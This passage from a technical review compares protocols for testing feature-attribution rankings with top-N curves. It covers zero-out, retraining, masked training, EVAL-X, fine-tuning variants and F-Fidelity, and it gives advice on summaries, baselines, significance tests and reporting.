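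The extra task lowered accuracy on complete inputs only slightly, by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets. The results ranged from a negligible gain to a loss of 1.5 points. Hase and colleagues then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random from a dataset of sentence pairs. Counterfactual Training raised accuracy on these texts by up to 22.9 points and eliminated most of the difference in accuracy between ways of hiding words. The largest remaining gap they report was 2.2 points, with 80% of the words removed.

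The training also changed the scores of explanations. One test measures how much confidence a network loses in its original prediction when it receives only the top-ranked tokens. On the sentence pairs, a search through random sets of tokens easily found fragments that raised an ordinary network's confidence 1.5 points above its level on the full text. For networks with Counterfactual Training, the best fragments from the same kind of search lowered confidence by 15.4 points. This suggests that many of the fragments that looked like excellent explanations scored well only because the ordinary network behaved erratically on incomplete text.

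The order of two attribution methods also reversed. On ordinary networks, confidence fell by 11.9 points for Anchors, which searches for a few words that fix the prediction, and by 20.0 points for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input. After Counterfactual Training, it fell by 31.0 points for Anchors and 27.1 for LIME. Hase and colleagues computed new explanations for the new networks, so the reversal may reflect changes in the explanations as well as in the test.

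The main advantage of this approach is that the network being judged is the one that makes the predictions. It also addresses the earlier objection that scores on unfamiliar inputs depend on the random seed and the model's prior, though Hase and colleagues don't guarantee that it entirely removes the influence of the seed and prior. However, it only works if the network's owner adopts it before training, because an auditor who applied it to a bank's existing model would be auditing a different model.

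### Dropout and variable masking rates

Ordinary input dropout does something similar, but it usually removes too few features to prepare a network for the small values of N on a top-N curve. With 37 measurements and a dropout rate of 30%, a network receives about 26 measurements on average. If each measurement drops out independently, the chance of receiving five or fewer is less than one in a hundred billion. Common versions of dropout also scale up the remaining values to compensate for the missing ones, but zero-out does not.

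A variable masking rate solves the first problem. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) leaves half of each batch intact and masks the other half, with a new rate between 0% and 100% drawn for each example. This trains the network at every N, not just at the four proportions in Counterfactual Training. The method starts from RoBERTa, a language model already trained to handle a special mask token. That original training masks only about 12% to 15% of tokens, and ordinary fine-tuning can make the network lose its ability to handle the token.

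Madsen and colleagues also check whether the masked inputs resemble the network's training inputs. They record the trained network's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then test whether the activations on texts masked by an attribution method follow the same distribution. A low p-value indicates that they don't, but a high one is weaker evidence that they do, because no statistical test can prove that two distributions are the same.

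They tested nine importance measures on 16 classification datasets, using five seeds. Measures that mask tokens generally did better than those based on gradients, which is partly expected because the test also masks tokens. One measure searches directly for the masking order that gives the best test score, so its success, like Dropout Feature Ranking's under zero-out, is not independent of the test.

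Madsen and colleagues also recalculate the ranking after each round of masking, unlike in an ordinary top-N curve. This prevents a redundant word from keeping a low rank after its duplicate is masked. The test therefore scores a procedure for choosing the next word to mask, so someone who wants to test one fixed list would skip the recalculation.

For tabular data, a network needs a way to distinguish a hidden value from a real zero. A second column that marks hidden values solves this, as long as the researcher uses it the same way during training and testing.

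### One evaluator for every set of features

Another option is to leave the original network alone and train a second one to do the scoring. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call this method EVAL-X. For every training example, they keep each feature with a probability of one half, independently of its value, and train the evaluator to predict the label from what remains. It maximizes

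E[log q(y | x_R)]

where R is the random set of kept features and q is the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label. They prove that an ideal evaluator learns the true probability of each label given any set of features.

One evaluator can therefore replace a huge number of retrained networks. To check this, Jethani and colleagues used three simulated datasets with 11 features and trained a separate network on each of the 2,048 possible feature sets. They scored the features chosen by four explanation methods with these networks and with the evaluator. The evaluator's AUROC was always slightly lower, by up to 0.027 on one dataset and up to 0.005 on the other two. The order of the methods was the same, except that two swapped places on the first dataset.

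EVAL-X was designed to detect explanations that encode the prediction. L2X, one of the methods tested, jointly trains a network that selects features and a network that makes predictions from them. On handwritten digits, it selected a single pixel per image, and its own predictor was right 96.0% of the time because the two networks had learned to encode the digit in the pixel's position. The EVAL-X evaluator had trained only on random masks, so it had not learned this code. Its accuracy with the same pixels was 11.4%, about the same as always answering "1".

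When the task was to recognize an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, accuracy with L2X's selections fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to guessing. Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, selects features for a predictor trained on random masks. Its accuracy on the digits fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections for 50 X-rays by how well they supported a diagnosis, and REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, compared with 3.57 for L2X.

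Keeping each feature with a probability of one half means the evaluator rarely trains on the small subsets at the left end of a top-N curve. With 784 pixels, it almost always receives between 300 and 500 of them, so a single pixel is very different from its training inputs. That may account for some of the drop in L2X's score. With 37 measurements, it would receive five or fewer only once in about 270,000 examples. Drawing N at random first, then choosing N features, would train it on many more small subsets.

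Random masks also don't remove every benefit of encoding. In the earlier example of three coin flips, the ranking uses c to decide whether to keep a or b. An ideal evaluator that receives only a predicts that the label equals a, with 70% confidence. But the ranking keeps a only when c is 1, and a then matches the label 90% of the time, so the evaluator is as accurate as a retrained network. Its cross-entropy is higher, at 0.44 compared with 0.33 for the retrained network, but still lower than the 0.61 it would be if we always kept a. Researchers using EVAL-X should therefore report the loss as well as the accuracy.

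### Whose behavior the evaluator measures

Hase and colleagues object that a specialized evaluator may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the original network. This objection is serious for an audit because the evaluator can predict from an exact copy of a feature, and give the copy full credit, even if the original network ignores the copy. Jethani and colleagues' definition also allows the target to be a trained model's output instead of the true label. Using the network's output as the target brings the evaluator closer to the network, but the copy would still get full credit because the output can be predicted from it.

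For a global ranking, an ideal evaluator gives the same score as ideal retraining with a flexible enough network. Anyone deciding which measurements to buy could train one evaluator, use it for every ranking and every N, and then confirm the most important comparisons by retraining.

The same proof also shows a drawback of training on masked inputs. A network that is flexible enough and can detect which values are hidden learns to make the best possible prediction from whatever features it receives, so its zero-out curve matches the ideal retrain curve. In the three-feature example, keeping x1 and x3 would give an error of 0.19 instead of 1.00, because the network would learn to replace x2 with 0.9·x1. The curve would be correct for this network, but it would no longer show how a network that always receives complete inputs uses x2. Training on masked inputs therefore removes part of the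 disagreement between zero-out and retraining by changing the network.

### Why negative scores survive removal

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing network, is a third way to reduce computation. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, from November 2025, combines fine-tuning with an argument for keep order that starts from a problem with negative attribution scores.

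An attribution method usually explains one class, and a feature gets a negative score if it counts as evidence for another. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so the most negative ones, which can be very informative, are removed last. In the paper's experiment on handwritten digits, a network retrained with 90% of the pixels removed in order of their integrated-gradients scores still reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% after random removal.

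Suppose a vertical stroke appears in 90% of 1s, 60% of 7s and no other digits, and that all digits are equally common. An image with the stroke has a 60% chance of being a 1 and a 40% chance of being a 7. A network treats the stroke as evidence for 1, so the stroke scores positively in pictures of 1s and negatively in pictures of 7s. ROAR removes it from the 1s and leaves it in the 7s. Every remaining stroke is in a 7, so the retrained network can use the stroke to recognize those 7s with certainty. The paper proves a general version of this result, using an approximation and the assumption that the shared feature is more common than the class.

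Even a feature that supports the correct class can get a negative score. Classifiers usually convert their raw outputs to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the classes compete. If 7 and 1 start out at 50% each, a feature that raises the raw output for 7 by 0.5 and the raw output for 1 by 2 lowers the probability of a 7 to 18%. The negative score is correct, but removing the feature last leaves useful evidence in the image.

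One solution is to rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the signs. The paper points out that redundant features can keep accuracy high after the top-ranked features are removed, so it recommends keeping the top-ranked features instead. The top features then have to be sufficient for the prediction, which is easier than including every feature that carries relevant information.

But signed scores still cause a problem under keep order. In the stroke example, keep order keeps the stroke in the 1s and removes it from the 7s, so every remaining stroke indicates a 1, whereas in complete images the stroke indicated a 1 only 60% of the time. The ranking has again added information about the class, and this time the extra accuracy improves its score. Under keep order, signed scores can therefore make a ranking look too good instead of too bad. This effect is a form of mask leakage,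 so it cannot affect a global ranking.

### Keep order on the two sets of results

KEAR is the paper's name for keep order with full retraining, the same protocol as KAR. The paper attributes Hooker and colleagues' poor verdict on KAR to comparing signed scores with unsigned ones. According to the paper, the unsigned methods, which squared their scores or took their variance, did far better in ROAR because they avoided the problem with negative scores.

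The ImageNet results given earlier support this argument. When the squared and variance methods are excluded, ROAR separated the rankings hardly better than KAR did. Accuracy across gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad varied by 3.6 points in ROAR with 90% of the pixels removed, and by 3.4 points in KAR with 10% kept.

The paper's own results show larger differences, at least partly because its datasets are different. In KAR, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients each beat a random ranking by about seven points on ImageNet and about 20 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent with 90% of the pixels removed, including those for two fine-tuning protocols, KAFT and KAFT-C.

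| Protocol | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| KEAR (higher is better) | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| KAFT (higher is better) | 42.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 | 70.0 |
| KAFT-C (higher is better) | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |

SmoothGrad's high KEAR score is less impressive next to its ROAR score. Networks retrained on its top tenth of pixels reached 83.5%, and those retrained on its bottom tenth reached 84.2%. Only integrated gradients did better with the top tenth than with the bottom tenth on all three of the paper's small datasets, by 2.0 points on the digits, 4.3 on CIFAR-10 and 11.3 on STL10, another set of photographs. The paper suggests reading the two scores together, which amounts to using DiffROAR.

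### Fine-tuning all the weights or only the last layer

Unlike ordinary retraining, KAFT (keep and fine-tune) starts from the original network's weights and keeps what the network has learned, to stay close to the network being explained. For each ranking and each fraction of pixels, it continues training on altered copies of 20% of the training images.

KAFT-C goes further by freezing everything except the last layer, which converts the network's internal features into class scores. It uses 10% of the training images. If it also uses a tenth of the epochs (passes through the data), training takes a hundredth of the computation, which is the 100-fold reduction the paper reports. In the three small experiments, KAFT-C took ten epochs and full training took 30, 80 or 300, so the reductions are roughly 30-, 80- and 300-fold. The computation needed to rank the training images falls only tenfold,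 and the test images still need rankings.

In the three-feature example, suppose the network's only hidden unit calculates x1 + x2 + 0.8·x3 and is frozen, so fine-tuning the last layer can only multiply the result by a number. If we keep x1 and x3, the best multiplier is about 1.55 and the error is 0.51, compared with 1.00 under zero-out and 0.19 under full retraining. If we keep x1 and x2, the error is 0.64 under all three protocols. Fine-tuning therefore favors x1 and x3, as full retraining does, while zero-out favors x1 and x2. Fine-tuning still has a higher error than full retraining when we keep x1 and x3, because the last layer can't raise the weight of x1 without also raising that of x3.

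Freezing the hidden layers also limits how much credit an unused copy can get. If those layers discard the copy, no change to the last layer can recover it, but fine-tuning all the weights can, given enough training. KAFT-C is therefore closer to a test of the original network than KAFT is, though its frozen layers still process unfamiliar inputs.

On ImageNet, much of the accuracy loss remains under KAFT-C. With a random 90% of pixels removed, a ResNet-50 reached 13.0% accuracy. In Hooker and colleagues' experiment, the same architecture reached 0.5% without retraining and 63.5% with it. The setups differ in other ways, but the gap between 13.0% and 63.5% is too large to support the idea that adjusting the last layer fully corrects for distribution shift.

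### The Swin transformer and a circular test

The paper used KAFT-C to compare six attribution methods on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and with Swin-T, a small version of the Swin transformer. Three of the methods have not appeared earlier in this report. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, expected gradients average integrated gradients over many starting images, and smoothed integrated gradients add noise along the path from the starting image to the real one. The table gives accuracy in percent with 10% of the pixels kept.

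| Ranking | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Gradients | 13.1 | 7.4 |
| Gradient × input | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 18.1 | 27.3 |
| Expected gradients | 22.1 | 19.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.7 | 9.9 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 35.6 | 42.9 |

Integrated gradients did well on the ResNet-50 but hardly better than random on Swin-T. The paper suggests that the network's output may barely change along most of the path, so that uninformative gradients dominate the average, or that features may cancel each other out. For the function (x1 − x2)², a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps x1 equal to x2, so both features get a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off this line, which may be why the smoothed version did so well.

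Both explanations are plausible, but they expose a weakness in how the paper validates its protocols. Before the small experiments, it predicted from theory that integrated gradients would beat SmoothGrad and that SmoothGrad would beat plain gradients. The paper took keep order's agreement with this prediction as a sign that the protocol works, but when KAFT-C put integrated gradients near the bottom on Swin-T, the paper concluded that the attribution method had failed. A researcher who trusted the theory completely would have to conclude that KAFT-C had failed.

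If the theory is in doubt, agreement with it can't validate a test. Integrated gradients also had an advantage because they measure each pixel against the same replacement value that the test uses. On CIFAR-10, their lead over SmoothGrad under KEAR was only 0.4 points, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.6, so full retraining did not clearly confirm the predicted order there. The agreement between KEAR, KAFT and KAFT-C adds little evidence, since all three use the same rankings and masks. Data with a known answer would be a more independent check.

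### F-Fidelity and deliberately damaged rankings

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) created rankings with a known order of quality by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the scores from a reasonable attribution method. A valid test should rate the less noisy versions higher. This assumes only that the original scores contain some information, and doesn't require a theory about which attribution method is best.

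F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy of the network once, on inputs with up to 10% of their features masked at random, and uses that copy to score every ranking. In remove order, it removes a random half of the top-ranked features and records whether the prediction is still correct. It repeats this 50 times and averages the results. It never removes more than 10% of the whole input, so the altered inputs resemble those used in fine-tuning. Keep order works the same way but removes a random part of the lower-ranked features.

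Fine-tuning made a large difference to image networks. When Zheng and colleagues set a random 10% of pixels to zero in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, a ResNet's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 41.8%. The fine-tuned copy scored 73.1% on complete images and 73.0% on the altered ones. Fine-tuning also made a vision transformer more stable, but it lowered accuracy on complete images from 50.3% to 46.9%, so the copy was a less exact substitute for the original.

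The table compares four tests on damaged rankings for the CIFAR-100 ResNet. A score of 1 means the test recovered the correct order, from least to most noise, and −1 means it reversed that order.

| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, remove order | Grad-CAM, remove order | Both methods, keep order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal, original network | 0.68 | −0.81 | 1.00 |
| Full removal, retrained network | 0.66 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
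| Partial removal, original network | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In remove order, F-Fidelity was clearly the best of the four for Grad-CAM, where retraining put the noisiest maps first. In keep order, all four tests, including the one closest to zero-out, recovered the correct order. The same happened on a larger image dataset. These results give someone drawing top-N curves little reason to abandon the simpler protocols on images, at least for telling a ranking from noisier versions of itself.

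Sensor data from boilers gave a different result. For a recurrent network tested in keep order, the scores were 0.22 for full removal with the original network, 0.36 for full removal with retraining, 0.53 for partial removal and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. On two text datasets, the original network already gave close to perfect scores. Zheng and colleagues recommend first masking 5% and 10% of the features at random, and using the simpler test if accuracy hardly changes.

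That check masks too few measurements for a top-N curve. With 37 measurements, masking 10% removes three or four, while the point at N = 5 removes 32. F-Fidelity has the same limitation, because its cap means it cannot test a prediction based on only five measurements. It will also often leave one member of a redundant group in place. Raising the cap would help, but Zheng and colleagues found that heavier masking during fine-tuning makes the copy agree less with the original network.

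The damaged rankings are also an imperfect check. Adding noise makes a smooth map rougher, so a test that only rewards smoothness could pass this check. And putting one method's damaged versions in the right order is easier than comparing two methods whose scores are both reasonable.

### The protocols side by side

The table shows how much training is needed, after the original network has been trained, to compare nine rankings at ten values of N with one seed and one fold. It includes ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their neighbors. "Masked training" covers Counterfactual Training and the variable-rate version for language models.

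| Protocol | Network judged | Further training | Main remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-out | the original | none | unfamiliar inputs; choice of replacement value |
| ROAD | the original | none | errors in the filled pixels; favors smooth maps in remove order |
| Retrain (KAR or KEAR, and ROAR) | a new network for each ranking and N | 90 full trainings | credit for features the original ignores; mask leakage with per-input rankings |
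| Masked training | the network itself, if trained this way from the start | none, but more work in the original training | the network learns to use substitutes for missing features |
| EVAL-X | one separate evaluator | 1 full training | credit for features the original ignores; little practice at small N |
| KAFT | the original after fine-tuning for each ranking and N | 90 short trainings | mask leakage; some remaining distribution shift |
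| KAFT-C | the original's frozen layers with a new last layer | 90 short trainings of one layer | substantial distribution shift; some mask leakage |
| F-Fidelity | one fine-tuned copy | 1 short training | removes too little to test small N; redundancy |

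## How to read the curves and report them

A top-N curve gives a score at every N, so when two curves cross, each ranking is better at some values of N. Researchers compare such curves by the score at an N fixed in advance, by the area under the curve, or by the smallest N that reaches a target score. These summaries can favor different rankings.

### Budget, area and target

The simplest way to compare rankings is at a fixed budget of N features. A clinic that can pay for five tests should compare the rankings at N = 5 and ignore the rest of the curve. It should choose the budget before looking at the results, because someone who first sees ten points on the curve can often find one where a favorite ranking leads.

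Area suits cases with no natural budget. Rajabinasab, Lautrup and colleagues (2024), in *FSDEM*, define it as

score = (1/(b − a)) ∫ₐᵇ g(N) dN

where g joins the measured points with straight lines and a and b are the ends of the chosen range. By the trapezoid rule, each interval adds its width times the average of the scores at its two ends. If the points are one feature apart, this means adding up all the scores, with the first and last at half weight.

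The three-feature example measures squared error, so lower is better. The order x1, x2, x3 has zero-out errors of 4.44, 1.64, 0.64 and 0. Its area, before dividing by the width of the range, is 2.22 + 1.64 + 0.64 + 0 = 4.50. The table gives the other areas, including the average over all six orders.

| Order | Zero-out area | Retrain area |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 4.50 | 3.69 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 4.86 | 3.24 |
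| Random | 5.46 | 4.38 |

Each protocol again gives the better score to a different order. The whole difference comes from N = 2, because the two orders keep the same features at every other N.

When two curves cross, which ranking has the better area can depend on the range of feature counts. On a dataset of skin diseases, Rajabinasab, Lautrup and colleagues found that a ranking by information gain had the better area between 21 and 26 features, while a chi-squared ranking had the better area between 26 and 31. They also propose a stability score based on the curve's average slope. That score depends almost entirely on the values near the two ends of the range, so it measures little of what happens between them.

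The smallest N that reaches a target is useful to someone who needs a certain level of performance from as few features as possible. In the three-feature example with retraining, reaching an error of 0.50 takes two features in the order x1, x3, x2 and three in the order x1, x2, x3. Reaching an error of 0.70 takes two features in either order.

Some researchers set the target where the curve levels off, which is possible only if it does level off. *Phase Transitions in Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2026) shows two curves for one protein-classification task. The AUROC levels off with physico-chemical features but rises smoothly over the whole range with structural features.

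A noisy curve can also reach the target at a single point by chance. A non-inferiority test guards against this by assuming that the smaller set is worse by more than a stated margin unless the data show otherwise. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) uses one to compare 50 blood measurements with 1,000 for detecting Parkinson's disease, with margins of 0.05 and 0.10 in AUROC.

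*FeatureCuts* (2025) includes a case where all three summaries disagree. The table gives the AUROC of boosted trees trained on the top features of an airline dataset, for two rankings made by scoring features one at a time.

| Features kept | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| F-test | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

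Mutual information leads with a budget of 200 features, but the F-test has the larger area under the curve, with an average of 0.633 against 0.618. If the target is 0.64, both methods reach it with 50 features. The area favors the F-test partly because more than half of the range lies above 500 features, where few people would want to work. Gaps of 0.01 may also be noise. Some of Chang and colleagues' curves also crossed in the 2017 data. When curves cross, it is safest to choose the summary that matches the decision and still print the whole curve.

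### Baselines

At N = 2, a random pair in the three-feature example has an average error of 0.88 under zero-out and 0.34 under retraining. The pair x1 and x2 has the model's two largest coefficients and an error of 0.64 under both protocols, so it is better than chance under zero-out but worse under retraining. A random pair usually includes x3, which reduces a retrained model's error more than a second feature with nearly the same information does.

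The area does not show this loss. Under retraining, the order x1, x2, x3 still beats the random average by 3.69 to 4.38, because it starts with a much better feature.

Something similar seems to happen on real images. *Worse than Random* (Rajabinasab, Houle and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods that select features without using the labels. On seven image datasets, several classic methods did worse than random selection, probably because they picked many neighboring pixels with the same information, while random choices covered the whole picture. Across all 23 datasets, no method was significantly better than random with any of five classifiers. This finding doesn't extend to methods that use the labels, which have an obvious advantage.

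The same study recommends many random rankings. It drew 100 and expressed each method's result as

Z = (method's score − random mean) / random standard deviation

When the researchers kept at most 10% of the features, the best and worst random rankings differed by up to about 0.2 in average score. Almost any method can therefore look good or bad when compared with a single random ranking.

Scoring 100 random rankings takes little compute under zero-out, but under retraining it would take 5,000 training runs with ten values of N and five folds. Comparing the tested ranking with 19 random rankings takes less compute. A random ranking would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 on a summary statistic chosen in advance.

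A single-feature baseline is a horizontal line showing the score of the best feature alone, with that feature chosen on the training data. With retraining, x1 alone has an error of 0.83, so adding x2 lowers the error by only 0.19. Without this line, a reader could think that both features contributed substantially to the fall from 4.44 to 0.64.

The third useful baseline is a model-free ranking, such as one based on each feature's correlation with the target. In the example, the covariance with the target is 1.9 for x1 and x2 and 0.8 for x3, so this ranking puts x1 and x2 first and matches the best zero-out curve. A method that produces the same order may be correct, but its curve is no evidence that it extracted anything from the network.

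Chang and colleagues found that their model-free ranking did well on the hospital and news datasets and much worse on the particle and music datasets. They suggest always including such simple rankings because the comparison also shows how complicated a dataset is. On the two easier datasets, methods had little room to outperform one another.

### When the two protocols disagree

In this table, "good" means clearly better than the random average for the same protocol and the same N.

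| Zero-out | Retrain | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The trained network uses the top features, and a new network can learn from them | Does a model-free ranking do as well? |
| Poor | Good | Redundancy, or a network that responds erratically to zeros | Do the kept features predict the removed ones? Does another replacement value change the score? |
| Good | Poor | Failed retraining, or top features that duplicate one another | Is the retrained network's loss higher than the zeroed network's? |
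| Poor | Poor | A bad ranking, or an N too small for any ranking to do well | Does any other ranking do better at this N? |

When the top N features score poorly under zero-out but well after retraining, the first step is to predict each removed feature from the kept ones. If the predictions are no better than a constant guess, a new network can recover little of the missing information, so the zeros are the more likely cause. If the predictions are good, the next step is to repeat zero-out with averaged random draws in place of zeros, and with networks trained from other seeds. Large changes in the scores suggest that the zeros are the problem, while stable scores suggest redundancy.

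Suppose we keep x1 and x3 in the example. x1 predicts 81% of the variance of x2, and the error is 1.00 whether we replace x2 with its mean or with averaged random draws. Both results correctly suggest redundancy. Filling in x2 with an estimate from x1 would not distinguish the causes, because it both restores the lost information and makes the input realistic.

A linear regression on centered features is another check. It cannot respond erratically to zeros, so any gap between its zero-out and retrain scores comes from redundancy. If it predicts about as well as the network on the full data but has a much smaller gap, the zeros probably cause much of the network's gap. Redundancy and erratic responses to zeros often occur together, because a zero is most unusual when a strongly correlated feature keeps its real value.

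A ranking may score well under zero-out but poorly under retraining. This points to a training failure if the retrained network has a higher loss than the zeroed network on the same features, because ideal training would do at least as well as zeroing. If the retrained network's training loss is also higher, it has not fitted its data, and longer training or less dropout may help. If only its test loss is higher, it has probably overfitted.

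A retrained loss that is no higher than the zero-out loss does not indicate a mistake. The pair x1 and x2 has the same error under both protocols, and it looks poor after retraining only because the random pairs improve.

### How sure we can be of a difference

A comparison of two rankings should use the same folds for both, so that a difficult set of test patients affects both scores. The researcher averages over seeds within each fold and then subtracts one ranking's score from the other's. This gives one difference per fold, so five folds with five seeds each give five differences, not 25.

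Even those five are not independent, because their training sets overlap. An ordinary t-test therefore finds false differences too often, as Benavoli, Corani and colleagues explain in *Time for a Change* (2016). The test should use Nadeau and Bengio's larger standard error, which is approximate because no unbiased estimate of the correlation between folds exists.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an example with 50 differences from ten-fold cross-validation, a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary test gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.00006, while the corrected test gives t = 1.73 and p = 0.09. Repeating the cross-validation more times would not make the corrected result significant at the 0.05 level. The correction includes the ratio of test size to training size, which stays at 1/9 however many differences there are, so t could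 never exceed 1.88 with this mean and standard deviation.

The folds must also keep related records together. In a constructed example by Baygin and colleagues, a classifier of brain recordings appears to be 97% accurate when recordings from one person fall on both sides of the split, and 71% accurate when each person's recordings stay on one side.

Testing each of the ten points on the curve creates ten chances of a false positive. It is simpler to calculate the chosen summary, such as the area, for each fold and run one test on those values. Benavoli and colleagues point out that statistical significance doesn't measure the size of a difference. In one comparison of two classifiers, the p-value fell from 0.077 to 0.048 when they used 100 differences instead of 15, though they describe the effect as very small. A p-value above 0.05 also doesn't show that two rankings are equally good. Reporting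 the size of the difference with an interval avoids both mistakes.

These tests cover the curve, but retraining the network that produced the ranking can change the ranking itself. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) ranked 351 biological molecules after repeated training runs. Even the molecules with the best average ranks sometimes fell toward the middle of the list, and some that usually ranked low occasionally came near the top.

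### Why correlated features have no settled order

In May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of correlated features cannot have all of the following properties:

- Faithful: if feature j is more important than feature k in a trained model, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
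- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

The proof assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, the training procedure can produce one model in which j is more important and another in which k is. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also ranks j above k for the second model, where k is more important, so it is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in the Lean language.

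Caraker and colleagues argue, partly informally, that the assumption holds when swapping the two features would leave the data's distribution unchanged, training is random, and the algorithm has no built-in bias toward either feature. Correlation alone does not guarantee it. The assumption fails if training always produces the same model, and it can fail if one feature clearly matters more than the other.

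Their experiments show how much this last condition matters. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on breast cancer data and measured flip rates, meaning how often two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Two measures of tumor size with a correlation of 0.98 flipped 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance flipped only 2% of the time.

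The simulations gave different results for how large the difference in importance must be to prevent flips. With a correlation of 0.9, one simulation still had a 40% flip rate when the features' true effects differed by 0.5, while another had no flips once they differed by 0.2.

Overall instability also depends on the setup. In the breast cancer data, 37% of all pairs had flip rates above 10% when each model had its own test set, compared with 23% when the training and test data were fixed. For neural networks, the figure was 87%, and in a control experiment, noise in the importance scores accounted for only a small part of that.

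The property to give up under the theorem depends, like the choice of protocol, on whether the ranking is meant to describe one network or the data. An auditor needs a ranking that is faithful to one network, so they should test it on that network with zero-out and accept that another network might have a different ranking. Someone studying the data can instead give up completeness, average the importance scores over many networks, and report ties.

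Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 models. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, this reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. For the two measures of tumor size, the rate fell only from 44.8% to 29.8%. The reported rate of zero with 50 models is probably an artifact, because they had trained only 50 models and every set of 50 would be the same. By their formula, reducing the rate for the tumor-size pair to 5% would take about 120 models.

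An unstable ranking can still have a stable curve. In the example, x1 and x2 are interchangeable, so the orders x1, x2, x3 and x2, x1, x3 have identical curves. But if a network puts all its weight on one of two copies, a ranking taken from another network may keep the unused copy instead, which worsens the zero-out score. A ranking for an audit should therefore come from the network being audited.

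### Ranking groups of features

Tied features can be ranked in tiers. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives the example of two features that cannot be reliably ordered, although both clearly rank above a third. The order within a tier is arbitrary, so the curve is most meaningful at the tier boundaries.

A researcher can also group correlated features from the start and remove each group as a unit. If we treat x1 and x2 as one group and x3 as another, the curve is 4.44, 0.64 and 0 under both protocols. The protocols agree because the groups are uncorrelated with each other. But the curve no longer shows that a clinic could manage without x2, so a buyer still has to choose within the group.

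Groups in real data often remain correlated with each other. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) retrained a model on the top one to nine groups of psychological and other measures. Three groups did almost as well as all nine, though the other six each had some importance. Groups also differ in size, so the horizontal axis should show the number of features or their cost as well as the number of groups.

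The method for scoring a group also needs checking. In *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score a feature or group by how consistently it moves in the same direction as the model's output. A score of 1 means it always does, ½ means there is no consistent direction, and 0 means it always moves in the opposite direction. A higher coma score goes with a lower risk of death, so sorting from high to low would put this important feature near the bottom. Sorting by distance from ½ would fix that. Sengupta and colleagues did not test their rankings by removing features, so the effect on a top-N curve is unknown.

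### What to report

Baygin and colleagues note that "we used ten-fold cross-validation" is not enough for a reader to judge a result. For a top-N curve, the report should state:

- the question, the protocol, whether the top features were kept or removed, and whether the ranking is global or per-input;
- the full ranking, the data and network that produced it, and how much it changes with the seed;
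- how the data were split, and what stayed together in one fold;
- for zero-out, the replacement value on the scale the network receives, and the treatment of categories and missing-value markers;
- for retraining, the architecture at each N, the settings, whether they were retuned, the stopping rule and the number of seeds;
- the score at every N, including zero and all the features, with the loss as well as any other measure;
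- the summary used to compare rankings, and whether it was chosen in advance;
- the baselines, with the number of random rankings and their mean and standard deviation;
- the size of each difference, its interval, and the correction for overlapping training sets;
- any correlated groups, and how ties were handled.
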